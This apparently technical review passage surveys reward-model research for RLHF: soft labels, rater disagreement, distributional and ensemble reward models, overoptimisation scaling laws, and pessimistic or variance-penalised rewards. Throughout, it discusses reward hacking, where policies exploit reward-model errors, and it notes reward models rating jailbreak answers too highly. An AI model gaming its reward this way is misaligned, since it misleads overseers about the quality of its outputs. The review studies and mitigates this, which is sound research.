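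The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing text. Their models always produced the most probable continuation, and a 55 per cent preference calls for only a small shift in probability, which may leave the worse response the more probable one. A reward model needs to predict how people's preferences are split, but a policy that gives one answer may do better by shifting strongly towards the response most people prefer. DPO uses the same probabilities to predict preferences and to generate text.

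GDPO uses the soft label as a weight, with a multiplier of 0.1 for a 55 per cent preference and 0.9 for a 95 per cent preference, so close pairs have little influence at first. But the loss still has no finite target for any preference above 50 per cent. GDPO's gains of two to three points over hard DPO therefore support using the spread to weight each pair, but do not show that the policy should reproduce the vote share. PaLM 2-L both labelled the pairs and judged the outputs, so the results do not show whether people would agree.

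*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) reports a different problem. Its own method labels pairs by construction: one prompt asks for a good response, another for a bad one, and the first response is labelled as preferred. As a baseline, the paper reproduced Constitutional AI with soft labels from LLaMA-7B, a small model. The resulting reward model picked the human-preferred response in 61 per cent of helpfulness comparisons, but gave that response an average probability of only 50.8 per cent. On harmlessness, it picked the human-preferred response only 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

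Yang and colleagues then rounded the labels to 0 or 1. GPT-4 compared the soft-label and hard-label versions of the baseline with RLCD on 1,000 prompts per task. On harmlessness, the baseline won 15.2 per cent of comparisons with soft labels and 14.7 per cent with hard ones. On helpfulness, it won 14.6 and 12.5 per cent. Hard labels raised its win rate only on story outlines, from 21.5 to 28.7 per cent.

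Weak preferences were thus not the baseline's main problem. If every reward is too small by the same factor, reducing the KL penalty coefficient β by that factor cancels the error exactly, and Yang and colleagues tuned β separately for the baseline and for their method. Labels that favor the wrong response are harder to correct for, and rounding turns a slight preference for the wrong response into a certain one.

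*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports mixed results for label smoothing, which it calls soft labels. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same human comparisons and measured preference strength by the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average favoured the response that the rater had rejected. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16 per cent of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest preference strength, 54 per cent of pairs near zero and 96 per cent of the 500 with the highest.

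Label smoothing helped on the strongest pairs, where hard labels let the training loss fall rapidly to zero and the model learned superficial patterns. It also limited the damage from labels that were probably wrong. It had almost no effect on ambiguous pairs, but a model trained only on those pairs was no better than chance, so no choice of loss could have helped much. Accuracy is also a poor test here because it doesn't measure whether the model correctly predicts that a gap is small.

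### What controlled comparisons settle

Soft labels may help by limiting the learned gap between two responses, by varying that limit from pair to pair, or both. The experiments from 2022 to 2024 do not separate these effects. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) objects that earlier soft-label studies lacked a label-smoothing control, which would apply the same limit to every pair.

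Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared majority labels, smoothed majority labels and soft labels. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with many human labels each, and measured how well the models predicted the full distribution of votes. Majority labels gave a log loss of 0.728, where lower is better. Smoothing them reduced the loss to 0.626, and soft labels reduced it to 0.510. Smoothing uses no information about how the votes were split on each image, so nearly half of the improvement could be had without it. Accuracy changed little, from 85.7 per cent with majority labels to 86.9 per cent with soft ones.

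Fixed rules helped even more on the cyberbullying data in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*. Ordinary smoothing lowered the Brier score only from 0.294 to 0.271, but a rule for ordered scales lowered it to 0.167 without using the votes. Training on the vote shares and then calibrating the model lowered it to 0.137.

In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's image experiment, hard labels redrawn from the votes during training matched soft labels, with a log loss of 0.505. When they drew each label once and kept it for 50 passes through the data, the loss rose to 0.669. With only five votes per image, redrawn hard labels did better than soft labels, at 0.560 against 0.586, although this comparison used five training runs per method.

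A soft label based on only a few raters can be as extreme as a hard label. If 70 per cent of people prefer a response, five random raters will all prefer it about 17 per cent of the time, giving a soft label of 100 per cent. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the observed distribution estimates the true one far better than any single vote does. That is a good reason to collect several votes, but a model trained to match five votes as if they were the exact distribution will also fit their sampling error.

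More votes per example also mean fewer examples for the same money. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained a small judge on 5,000 prompts with ten annotations each. The judge agreed with people more often and was better calibrated than before training, but it did worse than judges trained on more examples with one hard label each. The paper attributes this gap to the greater variety of data in the larger set.

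These results are fairly strong evidence against repeating a majority label as though it were certain, and weaker evidence for using soft labels over individual votes. They concern classifiers and judges, so it is still unclear whether the gain in calibration carries over to a policy trained on preference pairs. The poor results of soft DPO are a reason to doubt that it does.

### When a soft label helps

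A soft label for a Bradley-Terry reward model is useful when it is close to the share of raters who would prefer the response. If that share is 70 per cent but the labelling model outputs 98 per cent, the target reward gap between the two responses is 3.9 instead of 0.85, and the soft label acts much like a hard one. If the labelling model outputs 52 per cent, the target gap falls to 0.08, and the raters' preference is almost lost.

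An error that stretches or shrinks every gap by the same factor is easy to correct by temperature scaling or by changing β. Uneven errors do more damage. A labeller that is overconfident only when it favours long responses will exaggerate the reward for length, and rescaling every gap by the same factor will not remove that bias.

Soft labels also have to be calibrated to the right quantity, which is the share of raters who prefer a response. A judge may rightly be 95 per cent sure that most people prefer one response, even if only 60 per cent do. Using 95 per cent as the soft label would then greatly overstate the share of raters who prefer it. Developers can check for this error by comparing the labels with several human votes per pair on a sample of pairs. If the labels don't match the votes, individual human votes are the safer choice, even though each is a hard label.

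Few developers report checking whether a labeller's probabilities are calibrated. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) finds that LLM judges' probabilities tend to be overconfident and sensitive to the order of the options, and it lists only two of seven related methods as calibrated. It also reviews earlier methods that used such probabilities as rewards, none of which was tested for calibration on the policy's own responses during reinforcement learning. Those responses change during training, so a labeller that was calibrated on the starting model's responses may not stay calibrated.

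## What a scalar reward model leaves out

A reward model that returns one number for each response doesn't show how divided people are about it or how much evidence supports the score. Soft labels don't solve this. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley-Terry model can represent a split vote only by narrowing the gap between two rewards. But a narrow gap can also mean that everyone finds the two responses about equally good, or that the training data contained nothing like them.

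### Divided pairs get decisive scores

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested whether reward models distinguish pairs of responses that people disagree about from pairs they agree on. It used two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both responses from 1 to 5 in each of about 12,000 pairs. Leaving aside pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers also read a sample of the disagreements and noted their causes, often several per pair. Length played a part in 38 per cent of the sampled MultiPref disagreements and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 ones, while errors in a response played a part in only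 14 and 24 per cent.

They then trained reward models on these datasets, using either the combined label for each pair or every rater's judgment. The models scored the two responses about as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. For example, a model that predicted HelpSteer2 scores put the responses 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed, and 1.34 points apart when some raters strongly preferred one response and some the other. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the gap was 0.86.

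A small difference might still be useful if it were consistent, so Zhang and colleagues checked how often a divided pair had a narrower gap than an agreed pair. Guessing would give 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two large public reward models scored 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every vote did not help, because it made the MultiPref model less confident overall, not just where raters were split. Its average confidence on agreed pairs fell from 79 to 67 per cent.

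### Preference learning as an election

Because each response gets only one number, training has to merge conflicting opinions into a single ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out which ranking results. "Hidden context" is the paper's term for anything that influences a vote but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. If raters compare random pairs from a fixed set of responses, a Bradley-Terry model that ignores hidden context ranks the responses by Borda count, a voting rule based on each response's share of wins, as in the result by Halpern and colleagues.

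This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility. Suppose ten people judge how useful three responses are to them and vote exactly as the raters did in the earlier harm example.

| Response | Utility to six people | Utility to four people | Average utility | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 3.0 | 60% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 70% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 20% |

A has the highest average, and six of the ten people prefer it to either alternative. But B again gets the highest reward, because it has the largest share of wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head to head. The result also depends on which responses are compared. Without C, A beats B by six votes to four and gets the highest reward.

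In the harm example, the same votes came from scores that gave B the best average, so votes alone cannot show which response has the best average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, when there is hidden context, even unlimited comparisons do not always determine which response that is.

The two rankings agree if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. They differ when a response matters far more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the assistant mention it less, even though the few users who need the grant lose much more than the others gain.

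Giving strong preferences more weight could let a small group with extreme views outweigh everyone else. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to vote tactically. If the six people who like A voted for C over B, against their real opinion, B's share of wins would fall to 40 per cent and A would come first.

### Reward models that return a spread

Several designs replace the single number with a distribution, or with a score and a measure of its uncertainty. They all start from an embedding, the list of numbers a language model produces from the prompt and response.

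| Design | Output | Source of the spread | Mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Several rewards | Differences between trained models | Ignorance |
| Bayesian last layer | Mean and standard deviation | Lack of similar training pairs | Ignorance |
| Mean-and-variance head | Mean and variance | Conflicting votes | Disagreement |
| Quantile model | Set of percentiles | Varied scores | Disagreement |
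| Diffusion reward model | Random sample of rewards | Varied scores | Disagreement |

Developers can estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, which is a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The average of their rewards is the score, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. The rewards tend to differ more where training data is sparse. To save computation, the models can share one language model and differ only in a small final network, or in small sets of added weights called LoRA adapters. A related method, Monte Carlo dropout, scores a response many times with one model, each time switching off random parts of its last layer.

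Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between rewards, so the scores of each model in an ensemble can drift by a constant, and this drift would look like uncertainty. *RewardUQ* prevents it with a penalty that keeps each model's rewards centred near zero. Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that ensemble members can fail in the same way and agree on a wrong score. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of the variance. With five members, the typical error is about 71 per cent of the variance, and by the same formula it is still 32 per cent with 20.

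**Bayesian last layers.** This design keeps one model but treats the weights of its final layer as uncertain. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the uncertainty of a reward is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

Here z is the response's embedding, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in a training pair, and the sum runs over all training pairs. I is the identity matrix, and a smaller λ means more uncertainty before training. Suppose the embedding is a single feature with the value 1, and λ is 0.01. If no training pair differs in that feature, u is 10. If 100 pairs differ in it by 1, u falls to about 0.1.

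The formula for u does not depend on who won each comparison, so a thousand split votes reduce u as much as a thousand unanimous ones. This means u measures ignorance rather than disagreement. Computing u takes only one pass through the language model, but u does not reflect ignorance about anything the embedding leaves out.

**Mean-and-variance heads.** Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this design as one form of distributional preference learning. It assumes that the reward of a response varies from rater to rater along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is

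P(y preferred to y′) = Φ((μ − μ′)/√(σ² + σ′²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A close vote can now come from similar means or from large spreads. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that σ does not measure a lack of data, since it would remain with infinitely many votes.

Fang and colleagues show that votes alone do not fix the units of μ and σ, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. The model can still rank responses by how divisive they are. To fix the units, Fang and colleagues also record whether each response passes a low and a high threshold of quality. If 84 per cent of people would place a response above the low threshold and 16 per cent above the high one, μ lies halfway between the thresholds and σ is half the distance between them. In their experiments, other reward models or LLM judges supplied these labels,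 so errors in those models can distort the scale.

Training on graded votes also helps. When Zhang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance head on wins and losses alone, it predicted raters' choices only 53 per cent of the time on MultiPref and 57 per cent on HelpSteer2. Including ties, slight preferences and strong preferences raised accuracy to 66 and 68 per cent, matching Bradley-Terry. The score for distinguishing pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on rose from 0.55 to 0.62 on MultiPref, but only from 0.57 to 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A classifier that predicted the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2, with slightly lower accuracy.

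These results are modest, and work on ratings in general has found similarly modest results. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.45 between predicted and actual variance on three datasets. Models that learned the full distribution of ratings often tracked the variance better than models that learned to predict it directly.

A quantile model predicts a fixed set of percentiles of the score, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th. To learn the 90th percentile, training penalises a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The percentiles need not follow a bell curve, so they can describe a lopsided distribution. But they can be inconsistent, for example when the predicted 40th percentile is higher than the 50th.

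*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) adapts diffusion, a method best known from image generation. During training, random noise is added to a real score, and a small network learns to predict that noise from the noisy score, the amount of noise and the embedding. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise it predicts over ten steps. Doing this 32 times gives 32 scores. If some raters love a response and others hate it, these scores can form two clusters. A mean-and-variance head would put its single peak between them, at a score that perhaps nobody gave.

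The main version learned from 569,000 examples with scores for up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. A second version learned from pairs without scores. The researchers set the winner's target one point above the loser's in every pair, so the targets do not record how contested a preference was.

The last column of the table is approximate because a quantile or diffusion model's spread also includes real differences in quality that the embedding doesn't capture. An ensemble of mean-and-variance heads could estimate both disagreement, from the predicted variances, and ignorance, from the differences between the predicted means.

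### Comparing measures of ignorance

Most studies of reward models that estimate uncertainty pick one method and apply it directly. *RewardUQ* compares the quality of the uncertainty estimates from four methods: an ensemble of 20 small final networks, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, a DPO-trained model with Monte Carlo dropout, and a Bayesian last layer. It trains each on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tests it on RewardBench, a standard collection of pairs with a known better response. The starting models are either general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork models with up to 8 billion, which had already been trained as reward models on 26 million pairs.

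Each method gives every response an interval, which is its reward plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. The researchers combine accuracy and confidence in a ranking score:

score = CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are how many of each were confident. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right and is confident about 40 of those 80, but only 5 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its score is 40/84 − 5/36, or 0.34.

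Expected calibration error groups predictions with similar probabilities and averages the difference between the predicted and observed frequencies. A second calibration measure uses the upper and lower bounds on each probability and counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside them. Very wide bounds would produce few errors, so this measure is informative only alongside the ranking score.

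The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on one of the three datasets. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian layer and the small-network ensemble both use a frozen language model, and they did much better when it was a Skywork reward model. With general Qwen3 models, they did worse than LoRA adapters and dropout, which depend less on the quality of the initial embeddings. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. Calibration errors were similar across methods, typically below 10 percentage points for the probabilities and 4 for the bounds.

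The ranking score may be biased towards this conclusion, because it rises with accuracy even when the uncertainty estimate is worthless. If the model in the example were confident about all 100 predictions, its score would be 80/84 − 20/36, or 0.40, which is higher than before. A better starting model can therefore raise the score just by getting more pairs right. Developers should probably still choose a good reward model first and an uncertainty method second, but the finding doesn't show that the methods are equally good at recognising unfamiliar responses.

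### How closely the samples match human scores

Wang and colleagues compared their model's samples with the 0-to-4 ratings that several people gave each response in HelpSteer2. They measured how far, on average, probability would have to move along the scale to turn the predicted distribution into the raters' distribution. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 rating points. Predicting the overall distribution of ratings for every response gave 1.03, as did predicting a single score.

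For correctness, the diffusion model again had the shortest distance, 0.85 against 1.02 for the overall distribution. But the overall distribution did slightly better on two other measures of fit, even though it ignores the response. The comparison also leaves out quantile models and classifiers over the five possible ratings, which can also represent two peaks. It therefore supports predicting a distribution for each response, but not using diffusion in particular.

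Separate peaks in the samples were a weak sign of disagreement. They appeared for 56 per cent of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by two points or more, and for 63 per cent of those with both low and high ratings. But they also appeared for 38 per cent of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. From these figures, we can calculate that roughly 53 per cent of responses with separate peaks had ratings at least two points apart, compared with about 43 per cent of all responses.

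### Uses before any policy training

A distributional reward model can show that a dataset mixes different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained mean-and-variance heads without labels for which standard applied, and measured how much of the variation in reward the response explained. The share was 89 per cent for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined.

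The spread of predicted rewards also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a model. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25 per cent of jailbreak prompts. A distributional model, which assigns probabilities to a range of possible rewards, did so for 32 per cent when answers were ranked by their mean reward. Ranking them by the bottom 1 per cent of their predicted rewards reduced this to 13 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The low end of the distribution is informative here because a helpful but harmful answer scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, a clearer split than raters' disagreements usually show.

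Zhang and colleagues used predicted disagreement to find questionable items in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They ran their five-score classifier on answers from five leading models and read the 50 prompts with the highest predicted disagreement. In 42 per cent of these, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and in 16 per cent the request was ambiguous.

Spread can also identify decisions that are likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues used their diffusion model to choose the better response in each pair, then discarded the 30 per cent of choices for which the two sets of samples overlapped most. Accuracy on the rest rose from 81 to 88 per cent for helpfulness and from 74 to 79 per cent for harmlessness. The same approach also helped in picking the best of several answers to questions with checkable solutions, where accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points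 on average, with gains from 1.0 on a coding test to 6.2 on mathematics. These gains are relative to keeping every decision. A scalar model could also discard the pairs with the closest scores, so some of the benefit may not require a distribution.

The gains were much smaller when the model had to choose an answer every time. Wang and colleagues ranked answers by their mean score minus 0.4 standard deviations, which favours answers with consistent scores. This improved results in all nine settings they report, but by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. So far, the spread of scores has been most useful when a system can set doubtful cases aside, for instance by sending them to a stronger judge.

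## Optimising a policy against an uncertain reward

When a pipeline keeps the highest-scoring of many responses, that response's score tends to be too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Suppose a prompt has 16 equally good responses, and a reward model scores them with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero. The largest of the 16 errors averages 1.77 standard deviations, so the top score overstates quality by that much on average, even though the chosen response is no better than the rest. The overstatement grows to about 2.5 standard deviations with 100 responses and about 3.2 with 1,000.

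When responses do differ in quality, selection still helps, but it raises quality by less than it raises the score. If true quality is also normally distributed and varies as much as the errors do, about half of the winner's lead in score comes from higher quality.

Errors do more harm when they are larger for some responses than for others. Suppose eight familiar responses are each worth 1 and get exactly that score, while eight unfamiliar ones are each worth 0 and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 1. At least one unfamiliar response will score above 1 about 75 per cent of the time, so the top-scoring response will usually be a worse one. Subtracting one point from every unfamiliar score cuts that chance to 17 per cent.

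A perfect estimate of each response's expected reward would avoid the problem. It would move each noisy score towards the average for similar responses, with larger adjustments for noisier scores. This correction requires the noise level of each score, which a scalar reward model does not output.

### Overoptimisation

Policy training repeats this selection over many updates. Each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those that owe their scores to errors, and the policy gradually moves away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The classic demonstration, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose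 at first and then fell. Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

gain(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Removing the separate reward model therefore does not prevent overoptimisation.

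How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data the reward model had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified case in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

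where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit comes from selection. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and even a perfect reading of the data can do no better than pick the best of those. This limit grows very slowly. If p is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 21 per cent.

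To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve of this shape fitted the results with an R² of 97 to 99 per cent. They advise letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a faster increase risks overoptimisation. However, the bound is only an upper limit and does not predict how far quality falls once a policy is overoptimised.

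### A pessimistic reward

A KL penalty restrains the policy equally on every response, whether or not the reward model is reliable there. Pessimism instead lowers the reward where the estimate is uncertain. Hahami and colleagues derived a general formula for this in June 2026. They start from a distribution p over the reward of one response, which may come from an ensemble or a Bayesian last layer. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β · KL(Q ‖ p) for the change. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

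r_pess = minimum over Q of: E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

To solve this, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define a distribution Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β)/Z, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out the KL divergence between Q and Q* shows that, for every Q,

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β · log Z

Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative, and it equals zero when Q is Q*. The adversary therefore chooses Q*, which leaves

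r_pess = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Three simpler rules follow from this formula. When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary close to p, and r_pess approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary can change p with almost no penalty, and r_pess approaches the lowest possible reward, which for an ensemble is the minimum across its members. In between, expanding the formula in powers of 1/β gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, plus further terms that vanish if p is a normal distribution, so subtracting a multiple of the variance is exact for normal distributions and approximate for others.

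Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The scores have a mean of 1.2, a minimum of −2 and a variance of 2.56.

| β | Pessimistic reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.60 |

At β = 1, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two dissenting models from 20 to 93 per cent, and the variance rule is a little too lenient. At β = 0.25 it is far too harsh. Its value of −3.92 is below every model's score, so no weighting of the ten models could justify it. (Hahami and colleagues estimate the variance by dividing by nine instead of ten, which would lower the value further, to −4.49.)

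The choice of rule can reverse the effect of training. Suppose eight of a response's ten reward estimates are 2 and the other two are −2. With β at 1, a reward of 2 multiplies the response's original probability by 7.4 before rescaling, and a reward of −2 multiplies it by 0.14. Using the mean reward is equivalent to using the geometric mean of the ten factors, which is 3.3. Using the pessimistic reward is equivalent to using their harmonic mean, which is 0.63. Relative to a response with a reward of zero, the mean reward makes this response more common and the pessimistic reward makes it rarer.

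Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic counterpart, β · log E[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian argument with no adversary, so uncertainty does not by itself imply pessimism. At β = 1, this version would raise the reward in the example to 1.78. The argument for the pessimistic version is that optimisation favours outputs whose reward is overestimated. Their paper is theoretical and reports no training runs. They use the same β for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, but note that the two need not match. They recommend the variance rule as a default because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything finer than the variance. That default is risky when β is small and the scores fall into two clusters.

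### Ensembles and the errors they share

The three simple rules came from experiments that predate the theory. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five small reward models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preference labels and served as the gold standard. In half the set-ups, the researchers flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the ensemble's mean, its minimum, or its mean minus a multiple of its variance.

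One optimisation method was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score; n went as high as 12,500. All three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance rule) raised the final gold score above that of a single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. Averaging therefore accounted for much of the benefit. With noisy labels, however, the gold score under the mean eventually declined, while the minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimisation.

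The other was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later reported similar protection from an ensemble that needs less compute because its three small output layers share one language model.

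The best multiplier for the variance in the best-of-n experiments was 0.5, whereas the formula 1/(2β) gives 50 for a KL coefficient β of 0.01. The comparison is only rough because best-of-n has no KL coefficient. Hahami and colleagues suspect that a freely tuned multiplier partly makes up for badly calibrated variances.

Errors shared by all members of an ensemble also carry over into policy training. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles did better than single reward models, but several kinds of reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward to score well) survived because all the members had similar error patterns. If half of each member's error variance is common to all of them, averaging any number of members leaves that half in place, and the spread between them reflects only the other half.

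Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward model ensembles generalised better when their members had different pretraining seeds than when they differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. However, these more varied ensembles still did not eliminate reward hacking, and they require pretraining several language models, which is expensive.

### Steadier training from variance estimates

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much reward models disagree when their configuration and data are identical. They trained ten output layers on top of one frozen language model, using about 50,000 comparisons. On preferred responses from a standard benchmark, the variance across the ten scores averaged more than 4. The score gap between preferred and rejected responses also varied across the ten, so they did not differ merely by a constant. Because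 all ten shared one language model, their disagreement does not capture any error in what that model represents.

Their training method keeps the mean reward but multiplies the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its reward:

r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

The penalty for making a response more likely is therefore four times as large if its variance is 4 instead of 1. To test how reliable the results were, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO, all starting from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They scored the policies with a larger reward model, which had 8 billion parameters. The average reward was 0.34 with the new method and 0.31 with PPO, which is not a significant difference. But the variance between policies fell from 0.076 with PPO to 0.012 with the new method, and the share of policies that did worse than the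 starting model fell from 29 to 5 per cent.

The method therefore makes bad runs less common but does not improve results on average. Part of this benefit may come from a stronger KL penalty overall, since multiplying it by variances well above 1 restrains the policy more on most responses. A comparison with a uniformly larger penalty would show how much the variance estimates themselves contribute.

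Six further experiments used newer models as policies, and Gemini and DeepSeek models gave each response a range of plausible scores. Average reward again did not change significantly, and the risk of doing worse than the starting model fell by 5 to 29 percentage points. But the training reward was a random draw from each range, and the "true" reward was the midpoint of the same range. The experiments therefore tested protection against random noise around a correct value, but not against errors that make the whole range wrong.

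*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states the assumption behind such methods, that errors in the reward tend to be larger where uncertainty is greater. Its method discounts rewards when value estimates disagree or when annotators do. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial annotators, but the tests did not include language models. Because the method treats disagreement between people as a sign of error, a policy trained this way would avoid a response that divides people even if the average reward is exactly right.

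Calibration can make a variance estimate more trustworthy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. In the paper's example, four responses have an average score of 9. A brief, useful answer scores 8 and a padded one scores 20, so GRPO gives the useful answer −0.15 and the padded one +1.66.

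Their reward model predicts a set of quantiles, which divide the range of possible scores into equally likely bands. A technique called conformal prediction then calibrates intervals made from these bands. For each example in a held-out set, it counts how many neighbouring bands an interval needs in order to contain the known score. It then picks a number of bands large enough for 90 per cent of the examples and uses that number for every new response. Closely packed bands give a narrow interval, and widely spaced ones a wide interval. During training, the width of the interval determines a noise variance N, and the method multiplies the response's GRPO signal by

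S/(S + N)

where S is an estimate of the real variance in quality within the group. If S is 4, a response with N = 1 keeps 80 per cent of its signal, and one with N = 36 keeps 10 per cent.

This weighting ignores an uncertain response instead of penalising it. It also leaves the group's average unchanged, so the padded answer's score of 20 would still raise the average to 9, and the useful answer would still get a negative signal.

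Pan and colleagues report results only for predicting ratings. They evaluated each method on the half of the test responses for which it gave the lowest uncertainty. On three datasets their model explained 54, 79 and 99 per cent of the variance in ratings, against 53, 77 and 96 per cent for the best alternatives. They say in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they leave tests of policy training to future work. Those tests matter because the 90 per cent guarantee holds only for responses like those in the calibration set, and optimisation makes the policy's responses less like them.

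### When caution blocks improvement

A policy can also be too cautious, avoiding every response with an uncertain reward and so missing the ones that are better. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) attribute this to how standard robust training defines the worst case, which is the lowest reward the policy might get. Standard training maximises that reward. They propose minimising the largest possible regret instead, where regret is the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same true rewards.

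Suppose three responses score 3, 2 and 0, and the errors in these scores may add up to at most δ = 2. If π_i is the probability of response i and r_i is its score, the two rules are

worst-case reward: maximise Σ π_i r_i − δ · max π_i

worst-case regret: maximise Σ π_i r_i − max(r_i − δπ_i)

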